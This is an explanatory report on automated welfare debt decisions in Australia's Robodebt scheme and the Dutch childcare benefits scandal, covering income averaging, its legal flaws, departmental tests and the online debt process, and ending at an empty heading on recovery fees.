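# Automated welfare decisions in Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

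## The two benefit systems and how claims were checked before

Robodebt is the common name for a scheme the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Officials calculated many of the debts by income averaging, which means dividing a person's earnings for a year or a period of employment equally across its fortnights and treating the result as their earnings for each one. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the public inquiry into the scheme. Her July 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concluded that income averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with social security law. By then the government had cancelled the debts.

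The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) overlapped with Robodebt. The Benefits office (*Toeslagen*), the part of the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration that paid and recovered benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The sums the office demanded back could easily reach tens of thousands of euros per family, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). From 2013 the office used an algorithm, the risk classification model, to choose which applications to check. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

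Computers played different roles in the two scandals, and the difference is hard to understand without knowing how each benefit worked and how officials used to check claims.

### Australia: a benefit that follows the fortnight

Australia pays fortnightly income support to people such as the unemployed, students and low-income parents. During the Robodebt years, the Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the payments under the name Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and law. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on the scheme, the payment could fall once those earnings passed a threshold, and it fell further the more the person earned.

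The accounting period is short because someone who earns little or nothing in a given fortnight needs help in that fortnight, whatever they earned six months earlier. The Royal Commission made this point in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But the right payment then depends on the recipient doing a small calculation correctly 26 times a year.

One court case shows how easily that goes wrong. In the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the appellant had received youth allowance, a benefit for young students and jobseekers, while working a casual job at a grocery store. The store paid weekly, and its pay weeks did not line up with the benefit fortnight. The payslips gave only total hours and total pay, not the days worked, according to Australasian Lawyer's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth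 allowance debt case*. According to the High Court, Chaplin also consistently reported net pay for the two preceding working weeks, when the rules required the gross amount earned in the fortnight itself. In 2019, data from the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) showed the discrepancy, and DSS notified Chaplin of a debt.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and the department deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A recipient who earns $900 before tax should lose $400. If the recipient instead reports the $860 that reached their bank account, the department deducts only $380. The $20 overpayment is small enough to go unnoticed, but the same mistake every fortnight for a year adds up to $520.

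Irregular work, which is common among claimants, adds to the difficulty. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission, noted in an article republished by Austaxpolicy that around 53 per cent of Australia's casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. People also move on and off benefit. At the start of the 2015–16 financial year, about 783,000 people were receiving Newstart, then the main unemployment payment. About 500,000 more joined during the year and 325,000 left. Many recipients' tax records for a year therefore combine wages from weeks on benefit with wages from weeks when they claimed nothing.

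An overpayment can create a debt even when nobody has lied. Fraud requires a person to knowingly make a false report to get the money. Without prosecuting, Australian officials could penalise a person by adding a ten per cent recovery fee to the debt. They could do this if the person had refused or failed to provide income information, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income, without a reasonable excuse. The evidence Holmes heard indicated that deliberate cheating was rare. The preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times describes welfare fraud as minuscule and blames ministers of both main parties for giving the public a different impression.

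### The caseworker's check

Centrelink compared its records with tax data long before Robodebt. From 2004 it used pay-as-you-go (PAYG) data, in which employers report to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) what a person earned over a year or over the period of a job. A computer compared the employer's figure with the total the recipient had declared, and a difference between the two counted as a discrepancy.

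Complaints about Robodebt led the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to describe the earlier procedure for comparison in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). He reported that the matching found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. DHS ranked them with a risk matrix and investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious. Each of these went to a caseworker, whom Australian sources call a compliance officer.

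The officer read the file and contacted the recipient by letter and phone to check for a simple explanation. If an overpayment still looked likely, the officer sent a legal notice asking for payslips or similar documents. When the recipient could not supply them, or supplied too little, the officer used the department's statutory powers to get payroll records showing fortnightly earnings from the employer. Those figures went into a debt calculator called Multical, and the officer raised a debt if the result showed an overpayment. Departmental guidelines, as Glenn quoted them, allowed averaging only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted".

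Accounts differ slightly on how often staff contacted employers. A DHS deputy secretary told the Senate committee that staff always went to the individual first and to employers "in some cases". Under the department's 2004 protocol, employers were also a fallback. Either way, officials were responsible for obtaining missing evidence and had legal powers to do so.

In 2009–10, about 25.5 per cent of discrepancies ended with the recipient or the employer showing that the original payment had been correct, according to the Parliament of Australia. A mismatch was therefore a reason to ask questions but did not prove an overpayment. Since DHS concentrated on the files it thought riskiest, the share of false alarms may well have been higher among the files it never opened.

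DHS lacked the staff to review those unopened files, some 280,000 a year, but from 2010–11 it could store them. By early 2015 it had identified 866,857 possible overpayments across three financial years, which officials and ministers saw as uncollected money. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, Holmes thought this reasoning was poor because a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and because the 20,000 or so files that officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

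### The Netherlands: pay first, settle later

In the Netherlands, parents who work or study and send a child to a registered childcare provider can reclaim part of the cost through childcare benefit. The share depends mainly on family income. Amnesty International put it at up to 96 per cent for low-income households and 33.3 per cent for high-income ones.

The scheme and the general law on income-dependent benefits, under which the Benefits office paid it, both date from 2005. The law let the office pay an advance based on how much parents expected to earn and how many hours of childcare they expected to use. After the year ended, the office calculated the final entitlement from actual income and hours, and parents repaid any surplus. Paying in advance was attractive because a family that needs childcare to take a job cannot wait until the tax authorities have settled its income for the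 year.

Corrections were therefore a normal part of the scheme. For example, a family with childcare bills of €1,000 a month that expects an income low enough for the 96 per cent rate receives €11,520 over the year. If one parent picks up extra shifts in the autumn and the final income justifies only 86 per cent, the family's entitlement falls to €10,320 and it owes €1,200, even though every figure it gave was an honest estimate. A change in childcare hours can create a debt faster. If the child leaves the nursery at the end of October and the parents forget to report it until January, they owe two months of benefit, or €1,920. (The bills and the 86 per cent rate are made up for the example.) The families with the least money received the highest share of their costs, so they also had the most to pay back when something went wrong.

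Australian recipients could reasonably treat a fortnight's payment as final, whereas a Dutch parent's payments for the whole year stayed provisional until the office settled them. Fraud in the Dutch scheme meant conduct such as claiming for care that a child never received, rather than making a bad estimate.

Paying first did let criminals take an advance and disappear before the settlement. In April 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs had done this. They brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, had them open bank accounts and claim benefits, and sent them home. The affair became known as the "Bulgarian fraud" (*Bulgarenfraude*). It concerned rent and healthcare benefits, which the same office paid through the same system of advances. The amount was only a few million euros, but members of parliament demanded to know why the office paid before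 it checked, and Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible, survived a motion of no confidence.

Tougher control predated the Bulgarian affair. Amnesty International dated the turn to harsh and highly automated enforcement in childcare benefit from 2011, and traced the preoccupation with welfare fraud back to the 1980s and 1990s. The Bulgarian affair made leniency politically dangerous. In the same year, the Benefits office adopted the risk classification model, and the tax administration set up the team behind the CAF investigations, which treated every family using a suspect childcare agency as a suspect too. The National Ombudsman objected in 2013 that there was less benefit fraud than the government claimed. The remedy also fitted the offence poorly. The gangs had used false residents and quick exits, whereas the parents later suspected mostly lived where they said they did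 and had children in real nurseries.

### Selecting, calculating and deciding

A computer can do three separate jobs in a benefit system. It can select cases for attention. It can calculate an amount, such as the difference between what a person received and what the rules allowed. It can also issue a decision, such as a debt notice, without an official considering the file.

The usual terms are less precise than this. The glossary in *Xenophobic Machines* reserves "automated decision-making" for systems with no human involved and calls everything else "semi-automated", whether the software only picks files for review or also proposes the outcome. An official who is given only a name has to work out the outcome, which is a very different task from approving a sum the software has proposed.

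Selecting cases, calculating amounts and deciding whether there is a debt can be separate jobs, as they were in the older Australian check. Data-matching and the risk matrix selected cases. An officer chose the figures to enter into Multical, which did the arithmetic, and then decided whether there was a debt. In the online version of Robodebt, software did all three jobs when a recipient did not respond. The Dutch model selected cases, and caseworkers then examined the files.

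The harm a mistake does depends on where it occurs. Wrongly selecting someone for a check may cause only some paperwork, provided the check is fair and payments continue in the meantime. In the Netherlands, however, Amnesty International found that selection by the model led immediately to the suspension of benefits. A wrong calculation goes uncorrected only if nobody redoes it with better figures. A wrong decision stands until the person affected notices it, understands it and manages to overturn it.

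### Timeline of the two affairs

Robodebt's official name changed several times. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, lists the names PAYG Manual Intervention Process, Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. The most recent official account of how the scheme passed through government is the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The Australian and Dutch affairs coincidentally reached turning points within five days of each other in November 2019.

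| Date | Country | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Australia | Centrelink begins matching PAYG data with declared earnings | Glenn |
| June 2005 | Netherlands | The general law on income-dependent benefits provides for advances and later settlement | Amnesty International |
| April 2013 | Netherlands | The Bulgarian fraud becomes national news | Dutch television |
| 2013 | Netherlands | The Benefits office adopts the risk classification model | Amnesty International |
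| Late 2014 | Australia | DHS officials propose the scheme; DSS lawyers doubt that averaging fits the law | Tasmanian Times |
| 25 March 2015 | Australia | A cabinet committee approves the scheme as a budget measure | National Anti-Corruption Commission |
| April 2015 | Australia | The first pilot starts | Robodebt Royal Commission |
| September 2016 | Australia | DHS begins the full rollout of the OCI | Glenn |
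| August 2017 | Netherlands | The National Ombudsman criticises the harsh treatment of 232 families | Amnesty International |
| 2018 | Netherlands | The scandal comes to wide public attention | Amnesty International |
| 14 November 2019 | Netherlands | An official advisory committee publishes its interim report on the benefits system | Amnesty International |
| 19 November 2019 | Australia | The government announces that it will no longer raise debts solely on PAYG data | Tasmanian Times |
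| 2020 | Australia | The government announces refunds and cancels the averaged debts | Tasmanian Times |
| 17 December 2020 | Netherlands | A parliamentary committee calls the injustice to parents unprecedented | Amnesty International |
| 15 January 2021 | Netherlands | The cabinet responds to the committee's report and resigns | Amnesty International |

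## How income averaging turned a year's earnings into a debt

In the older check, a compliance officer normally took the fortnightly earnings for the debt calculator from payslips or the employer's payroll. Robodebt still needed a figure for each fortnight because the benefit rules had not changed, but its PAYG data gave only a total for each job and the dates the employer had entered. Income averaging, which officials also called "smoothing" or "apportioning", produced the fortnightly figures by dividing each total evenly across the period between those dates.

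### The calculation

For a job that the employer's record spreads over a full year, the method comes down to three lines:

- averaged income = annual earnings ÷ 26
- overpayment for a fortnight = benefit paid − benefit due on the averaged income
- debt = the overpayments for all the fortnights on benefit, added together

According to the Royal Commission's description of the method, reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the computer often averaged income over whatever employment period the employer had indicated, so the divisor was not always 26. The employer's dates did not always match the time the person had actually worked.

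The second line depends on the income test. In 2010–11, the earliest year the scheme covered, a single adult without children received at most about A$470 a fortnight on Newstart. The first $62 of fortnightly earnings, known as the free area, did not reduce the benefit. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $62 and $250 and by 60 cents for each dollar above $250, rates known as the taper. It reached zero at earnings of about $877.

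Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of that financial year, a total of $26,000. The job then ends, and they spend the other 13 fortnights on Newstart with no earnings. They report this correctly each fortnight and receive $470 each time, or $6,110 in all, so they owe nothing.

If the employer's record covers the whole year, averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 without work. At $1,000, the income test reduces the benefit by $94 for earnings between $62 and $250 and by $450 for earnings above that. The total reduction of $544 is more than the whole benefit, so on these figures the person should have received nothing. The calculation therefore produces an overpayment of $470 in each of the 13 fortnights and a debt of $6,110. A ten per cent recovery fee would bring it to $6,721.

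If the employer had entered the real end date, the computer would have divided the earnings by 13 and assigned $2,000 to each fortnight worked. The recipient was not on benefit in any of those fortnights, so there would have been no debt. The entire $6,110 debt in this example comes from one wrong date on the employer's form.

Averaging causes no error when pay is steady. A recipient who earns $200 every fortnight earns $5,200 a year, and dividing that by 26 gives $200 again. The correct deduction is $69 a fortnight. If this person had reported only $150 each fortnight, Centrelink would have deducted $44 each time, and averaging would give the correct overpayment of $25 a fortnight, or $650 for the year.

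### Why the errors do not cancel out

The timing of a person's earnings affects how much benefit they are due over a year, because the income test is non-linear. The first $62 earned in a fortnight doesn't reduce the benefit, the next dollars reduce it by 50 cents each, later ones reduce it by 60 cents each, and once the benefit has run out, further earnings have no effect. If every dollar reduced the benefit by the same amount, averaging would be roughly fair for someone on benefit all year, since a figure that was too high for one fortnight would be too low for another.

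The table uses the same 2010–11 rates to show three people who each earn $5,200 over 26 fortnights on Newstart. It leaves out Working Credit, a concession that let recipients keep more of their benefit when they took up work.

| How the $5,200 arrives | Correct deductions for the year | Deductions after averaging | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 every fortnight | $1,794 | $1,794 | None |
| $400 every second fortnight | $2,392 | $1,794 | $598 too little |
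| $2,600 in each of two fortnights | $940 | $1,794 | $854 too much |

Averaging favours the second person, who gets the free area 26 times instead of 13 and avoids the 60-cent rate. It disadvantages the third, because most of the earnings in the two busy fortnights were above the point where the benefit ran out and so did not reduce it further. Averaging moves those earnings into the 24 fortnights without work, where they do reduce the benefit. DSS officials recognised in November 2014 that a debt calculated from averaged income could be either too low or too high.

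Averaging usually disadvantaged people who were on benefit for only part of the year. Wages they earned while off benefit, however large, did not affect their entitlement, but averaging counted some of those wages in the fortnights when they were on benefit. Because people generally earn more when they are not claiming, the averaged figure for those fortnights tended to be too high.

The computer was also more likely to flag the people for whom averaging worked worst. If a recipient claimed all year and reported every dollar they earned, their declared total would match the employer's. Someone who claimed for six months had no reason to tell Centrelink about wages from the other six, but the employer's total could include those wages and make an honest record look like under-reporting. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DSS official Andrew Whitecross told DHS in January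 2015 that averaging could at most flag possible discrepancies, and only for people who were on benefit throughout the period the tax record covered.

Students were vulnerable to this error because the Australian tax year starts in July and the academic year starts around January. A person who works full-time until December and then enrols has almost the same earnings record as the person in the $26,000 example. This happened to Deanna Amato, who later brought the test case against the scheme. People between jobs have the same problem at any time of year. Casual workers can have it too, and their hours also vary while they are on benefit. In 2014, nearly 40 per cent of casual workers did not work the same hours each week.

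### How rare steady earnings were

For the Royal Commission, Peter Whiteford tested the assumption of steady earnings using DSS data on people who received benefits between 2010–11 and 2018–19. He looked at Newstart, Youth Allowance, Austudy (a payment for older students) and two payments for parents. Between 2016 and 2019, recipients of these five benefits made up around 91 per cent of the people whose records DHS reviewed for discrepancies.

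As Whiteford reported in his article for Austaxpolicy, very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over a financial year:

- less than 3 per cent of those on youth payments
- around 5 per cent of those on Newstart or Austudy
- between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments

Of the people whose income varied, more than 90 per cent had periods when it was over $100 a fortnight away from their average, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it was over $200 away. With swings this large, a strict definition of "stable", under which a single extra shift might disqualify someone, is probably not the main reason so few people had stable incomes. Under the 2010–11 taper, a $200 error in earnings above the free area changed that fortnight's benefit by $100 to $120, as long as some benefit remained.

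Recipients of the two largest payments, Newstart and Youth Allowance, made up 75 per cent of the people affected by Robodebt, and only 20 to 40 per cent of people on these payments had earnings while on benefit. The rest earned nothing in any fortnight they claimed, so any wages that averaging assigned to those fortnights were wrong.

Whiteford's figures are strong evidence that DHS could not presume steady pay without checking, and the presumption was wrong for nearly everyone who had earnings. The figures do not show how many debts were false, or how large the errors were, because he studied income patterns and did not recalculate debts. Benefit records presumably also omit wages that people hid from Centrelink, but those wages would have to be remarkably regular for the assumption of steady pay to hold.

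Governments had encouraged this irregular work. Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to get recipients into part-time and casual jobs, through measures such as Working Credit and a similar Income Bank for students. Whiteford had written about the flaw in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

### What the department's own tests showed

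DHS staff tested income averaging on past records before the government approved it. On 27 November 2014, Bianca Norris, a project officer, sent a colleague an analysis of hypothetical debts. When staff applied averaging to the 2010–11 data, 94 per cent of cases produced an overpayment.

The test showed that the method would turn almost any mismatch into a debt unless somebody supplied better information. The 94 per cent figure is not the share of people who had been overpaid, which a smoothed calculation cannot establish, or the share of debts that were false. Some of these people had certainly under-reported, and averaging would have found a debt for many of them, though not always the right one.

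The older manual check cleared about a quarter of discrepancies in 2009–10, whereas income averaging cleared only 6 per cent. The figures come from different years and different sets of files, so the gap does not measure the number of false debts. But the manual check had concentrated on the most suspicious files, which should be cleared less often, so the even lower rate under averaging should have worried anyone who compared them.

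The second test result, in a December 2014 planning document covering the whole backlog of 866,857 unreviewed records, was that smoothing increased debts by 13.06 per cent. This is better evidence of bias because the smoothed debts were higher overall than some other estimate of the same debts. If the same ratio had held for the $1.2 billion that DHS was hoping to gain a month later, smoothing would have created about $139 million of it.

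The same 13.06 per cent increase in the total could affect individual debts very differently. If ten people owed $1,000 each, averaging might raise every debt to $1,130.60, or leave nine unchanged and raise the tenth to $2,306. In another group, it might wipe out several real debts while creating larger ones for people who owed nothing. The comparison figure was probably an estimate too, because officers had never collected payslips for most of these records. The percentage shows that staff knew averaging pushed debts upwards, but it probably gave them little idea of what would happen to someone like the worker with $26,000.

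The results of the first pilot, in 2015, implied that 60 per cent of planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they rested on averaging, according to Royal Commission extracts published by Self Employed Australia. This percentage measures how often DHS would have to rely on averaging, not how often a later check found an error.

### What the Social Security Act required

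An annual income test can be lawful. Dutch childcare benefit used one, and Australia's Family Tax Benefit still does. The payments Robodebt reviewed had a different test, which the scheme replaced with averaging without a change in the law.

Under the Social Security Act 1991, officials work out each payment with a "rate calculator", a series of numbered instructions. In the youth allowance version, which the High Court of Australia explained in its 2026 *Chaplin* judgment, an official starts with the maximum rate, applies the income test for the fortnight and divides the result by 14 to get a daily rate. During the Robodebt years, income generally counted in the fortnight when the person "first earned, derived or received" it. A person earns wages when they do the work that gives them a legal right to the money, and receives them when the money arrives. "Derived" covers a legal right to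 income from other sources.

An overpaid benefit is recoverable only where the Act expressly makes it so. The main provision, section 1223, applies when a person was not entitled to the payment. To reduce a rate, an official must be "satisfied" that it was higher than the law allowed. An official cannot be satisfied about a particular fortnight from an annual total, since a person who earned $26,000 in a year could have earned $1,000, $2,000 or nothing in that fortnight. In written argument for a recipient, Victoria Legal Aid called the financial year an "irrelevant and arbitrary period" and the conclusion that DHS drew from it "predictive and speculative".

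In June 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the DHS compliance branch, wrote that the legislation was "not a barrier" because section 1068-G8 of the Act allowed averaging. That October, another official circulated a summary of the law that made the same argument.

Section 1068 contains the rate calculator for Newstart. Point G8 of that section spreads income over time, but only for people whose employer pays them at intervals longer than a fortnight, where the timing and size of the payments are reasonably predictable. For example, if a recipient earns a monthly salary of $3,000 for 30 days' work, the law treats it as $100 a day, so $1,400 counts as income for a fortnight wholly inside that month.

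A PAYG total usually adds together many weekly or fortnightly payments, so it is not a payment of this kind. It also does not show whether those payments were regular. DHS used point G8 to justify assuming regular pay without evidence, even though G8 requires that evidence.

Other parts of the Act also suggest that it gave no general power to average income. The High Court described the exceptions to the youth allowance timing rule as provisions for specified types of payment. The contents list of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Social Security Act 1991* (1991), in the version in force in June 2017, includes one section on amounts that a person is taken to receive over 12 months and another on attributing pensioners' employment income over a period. Parliament wrote specific rules where it wanted to spread income over time, and a general power to average would have made those rules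 largely pointless.

When DSS objected to the proposal in January 2015, Ryman also argued that no legislation stated how officials should calculate a debt. This may have been right in a narrow sense, but it did not help his case, because a debt is the difference between what a person received and what they were entitled to, and the Act sets out the entitlement in detail. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later named the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law" among the causes of what went wrong.

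In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement of a class action over the debts. Justice Bernard Murphy declared a debt decision invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government had relied solely on averaged PAYG data to assume that the person earned more than they reported. The declaration does not cover cases where the government had other evidence for the assumption, such as evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly amount. For the recipient who really did earn $200 every fortnight, a contract or a few payslips showing steady pay could have supported the same calculation.

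Income apportionment, a related method, continued after the dispute over annual data. When payslips did not line up with benefit fortnights, Centrelink spread the pay on each slip across the days it covered. The University of Sydney's *the ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes this method as comparable to income averaging, because both could assign earnings to days and fortnights when a person had not worked. However, apportioning a weekly payslip can misplace earnings by a few days, while averaging an annual total can misplace them by most of a year.

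Centrelink stopped using apportionment in 2020, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found it unlawful three years later. *Chaplin* then settled how officials should have treated such payslips under the rules in force before 7 December 2020. If they knew when a person received the pay but could not tell in which fortnight the person had earned it, they had to count it in the fortnight it was received. The case concerned weekly payslips, not annual tax data, but its reasoning makes Robodebt's method hard to defend, because PAYG totals showed neither when a person earned the pay nor when they received it.

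### Was averaging a long-standing practice?

Defenders of the scheme have argued that Centrelink had always averaged income when it lacked better information. Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as Minister for Social Services and later became prime minister, told the Royal Commission that officials had informed him this was an established practice. The Commission did not accept this. Four officials from the Department of Social Services testified that they knew of no such practice, and the department's brief to Morrison described the existing checks as manual and staff-intensive.

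The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard more evidence and disagreed in 2026, finding that agencies had used averaging as a last resort for more than 30 years. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, cited this as proof that his evidence had not been untrue. The later finding is more convincing on whether the practice existed, and it fits the departmental guidelines that the Ombudsman quoted in 2017. The Commission did not decide whether anyone had told Morrison about the practice before the cabinet committee met.

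Robodebt used averaging differently from the older practice. The passage that Morrison quoted describes a compliance officer averaging income when, "after thorough examination", the officer still could not find enough information. The Royal Commission added that officers had often averaged income with the recipient's agreement that the result reflected their actual earnings. Such agreement is evidence that the recipient's pay was steady. Under Robodebt, a recipient's failure to respond was enough to trigger averaging, and no officer first looked for records elsewhere.

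In the old system, missing evidence therefore meant that officials had looked for fortnightly records and failed to find them, perhaps because the employer had closed. In the new system, it meant only that DHS had not asked for the records, which the employer might still have had in its payroll system.

Ryman and his manager, Scott Britton, maintained that there was no difference in principle, and both inquiries accepted that they honestly believed this. But Ryman's 2014 minute noted that averaging was suitable only as a last resort under departmental policy, and their branch's draft proposal that December stated that the policy would have to change.

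The age of a practice also doesn't settle whether it was lawful. Some older averaged debts may have had the same defect, where an officer had searched and found nothing to suggest steady earnings. The search would have made a false debt less likely, but the average still would not have been evidence. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) called the claim of long-standing lawful practice a "suspect narrative" that senior officials had promoted without getting independent advice. The practice was old, but the 2026 findings undermine the claim that it was lawful. Its age gave DHS no authority to apply it automatically to hundreds of thousands of people whose earnings nobody had checked.

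## How the Australian system went from a data mismatch to a debt notice

DHS turned to automatic averaging because it lacked the staff to review most mismatches. Jan Bailey, a DHS manager, described the problem in an email of 12 November 2014 that the National Anti-Corruption Commission later quoted. Tax data for 2013–14 had produced matches for 260,000 customers, but the department could review only about 30,000 of the riskiest that year. At that pace, the backlog of 866,857 matches from the three previous years alone would have taken 29 years to clear.

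### Taking staff out of the review

DHS's compliance branch had outlined a way around the shortage in March 2014. Officials would send recipients the tax data and apply it to their records if the recipients did nothing. That April, Jason Ryman, the director who later defended the legality of averaging, asked colleagues why they needed "additional verification" of data from a trusted third party. By January 2015 the idea was in a ministerial brief, which described tax data as "the default" unless recipients wanted to and could provide something better.

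The savings forecast depended on this default. In November 2014 Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for compliance, expected savings of close to $1 billion over four years. The estimate was $1.2 billion in the January brief and $1.1 billion in the version that went to cabinet in March. According to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, this measure was the largest part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

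The $1.1 billion works out to a gross figure of about $1,270 for each of the 866,857 files, so any staff time spent on a file reduced the gain. Glenn listed the main sources of efficiency, each of which replaced work that compliance officers used to do: DHS would stop asking employers for information, send its letters automatically, move the calculation online and have recipients type in their own earnings.

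The Royal Commission identified five departures from earlier practice:

1. DHS treated PAYG data as its primary source on earnings and acted on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.
2. Recipients had to disprove the department's figure, where officers had previously investigated it.
3. Averaging became automatic whenever a recipient did not supply other figures that DHS accepted.
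4. DHS intended most cases to run entirely online, with as little staff involvement as possible.
5. Reviews went back about five years, where earlier ones had dealt with one year at a time.

The fifth change made the second much harder on recipients. When the scheme began, DHS told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

### Matching and selecting files

The table shows the steps in the OCI, the online version of the scheme, in late 2016, when the process was most automated.

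| Step | What went in | What came out | Did a person look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matching | Names, birth dates and past addresses | Tax records for the people matched | Not at individual files |
| Selection | Employers' totals and declared earnings | Discrepancies weighted by risk | Not at individual files |
| First letter | A selected discrepancy | A request to go online within 21 days | No |
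| Online portal | The recipient's answers | Accepted figures, or an "error" | Only after an error or a request for help |
| Calculation and notice | PAYG data and any accepted figures | A debt notice, if the software found a debt | Not if the recipient was silent or accepted the data |
| Recovery fee | Silence, or an answer to one question | Ten per cent added to the debt | No |
| Collection | An unpaid debt | Deductions, debt collectors or seized money | Usually not |

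DHS sent data to the tax office and got matched data back, creating a new file for each year of the scheme, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. DHS left out tax file numbers, which uniquely identify taxpayers, because the law restricted their use to a separate matching programme. DHS told Glenn it sent about 80 million identities and received about 6 million matches. Eighty million is more than three times Australia's population, presumably because former names and addresses produced several entries for one person.

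DHS reported that matching people by name and address led to only about 20 mistaken identities a year. Employers' names and dates caused more trouble. The software used "fuzzy logic", a set of rules for ignoring trivial differences such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in a company's name, but it could still fail to match "Maccas" in a recipient's declaration with "McDonald's" in the employer's record. It could then count the same wages as income from two jobs, doubling the recipient's apparent earnings. Before July 2016, an officer could have resolved this by looking up the business number or asking the recipient.

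Selection depended mainly on how long the person had been on benefit that year and how far the income reported by the employer exceeded the income the person had declared. DHS had already given its officers the riskiest 20,000 or so files from each year. In 2015 it assigned another 100,000 to a manual version of the new process, and the rest went to the OCI. The least suspicious files therefore got the least human attention, and Glenn pointed out that they might include a higher proportion of mismatches that were not debts.

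DHS kept some people out of the fully automated process, including those who lived in remote areas, needed an interpreter or had a vulnerability flag on their record. But it had designed the flags for jobseekers, so someone who became ill or homeless after they stopped receiving benefits might not have one.

### The letter and the portal

DHS sent the first letter either to the recipient's account on myGov, the government's online mailbox, or to their last known address. Many recipients had stopped receiving benefits years earlier. One of Glenn's complainants, Ms B, had claimed Newstart for six weeks in 2010–11 before finding full-time work. While she was overseas, DHS sent her letters to her parents' house, where she no longer lived. Another, Ms G, had set up her myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found her letters there after text messages alerted her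 to a debt.

After taking advice on "behavioural insights", DHS staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letter so that people would have to respond online. Officers also had instructions to send callers back to the portal. The letters included the number from 20 January 2017, after the Ombudsman's office recommended it.

People who did log in could still be given a wrong debt. DHS had asked them to "confirm" their income, and the figure on the screen was often their correct total for the year. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his on 22 October 2016. He told Glenn he had claimed Newstart only when he had no work. The software averaged his pay across the period of employment, and DHS wrote to him the next day to say he owed $3,777.43. The debt fell to zero after he supplied more detail about his earnings.

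The portal let recipients enter their pay for each fortnight, but the option was easy to miss. Ms D had payslips, a diary of her hours and a tax return, but could not work out where to enter her fortnightly earnings. She accepted the tax data and received a debt of $2,203.24. A staff member later recalculated the debt from her payslips and got $332.21.

The 2015 pilots had already shown DHS how people were likely to respond. Only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax data. Including the people who never made contact, about 80 per cent of cases therefore relied on the employer's figures. The OCI produced a similar result. By 27 January 2017, according to DHS's figures, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to it, had debts based on averaging.

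### From the deadline to the debt

If a recipient had not gone online after 14 days, the OCI sent a reminder. If the recipient also missed the new deadline, the software averaged the employer's total and issued a debt notice without any official reviewing the file.

The software also averaged income when a recipient gave only a partial answer, spreading the unaccounted-for income evenly over the fortnights they had not filled in. Suppose an employer reported $11,000 for a year, and the recipient entered payslips totalling $8,000 for 20 of the 26 fortnights. The software would assign $500 to each of the other six, even if the recipient had earned the whole $3,000 in one of them.

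When a recipient's figures fell outside set tolerances, the software flagged an "error" and a compliance officer reviewed it. The officer might ask for payslips. If the figures remained unverified and still seemed unreasonable, DHS used the tax data.

The case of a woman Glenn called Ms H shows how serious the errors could be. On 30 September 2016 DHS wrote to her about her earnings in 2010–11 and 2011–12. She did not respond, and the software averaged her pay from one employer over the whole of 2010–11. Her debt came to $5,874.53. She had left that job in November 2010, and Centrelink already had this on record because it had confirmed the date with the employer that December.

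Ms H challenged the debt on 3 November with bank statements and an employment contract. Under DHS's rules, her statement that she had left the job should have stopped the online process and prompted a call from an officer. Instead, an officer decided on 23 November that she had worked there all year. The next day, DHS wrongly told her by letter that she did not need to do anything more. Staff later sent her back to the portal and told her that contacting her former employer was her responsibility. DHS finally reduced the debt to zero on 18 January 2017. The lack of a human reviewer explains how the debt arose, but it does not explain why the debt lasted so long, because several people had handled her file by then.

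In January 2017, a Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers "are not allowed to check the results" against evidence that people had already provided, according to Royal Commission extracts published by Self Employed Australia. The worker also said the system made errors such as doubling income, wrongly including income and miscalculating benefit payments. DHS publicly dismissed these claims as incorrect, but it also introduced a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation of some of them.

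The debt notice did not explain the calculation. It told recipients to go online for details or to provide more information. Recipients with new evidence could ask for any number of reassessments. Ms D made her first request online, and a text message upholding the debt arrived at two o'clock the next morning.

DHS reported that about 20 per cent of OCI discrepancies ended without a debt after it contacted the recipient. Journalists and critics called this an error rate. Glenn objected that asking people to explain a discrepancy was reasonable and that the older manual check had cleared a similar share. He was right about what the figure measured, but it covered only people who had given an explanation, so it does not show how many of the majority who gave none received a false debt.

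### The recovery fee and collection

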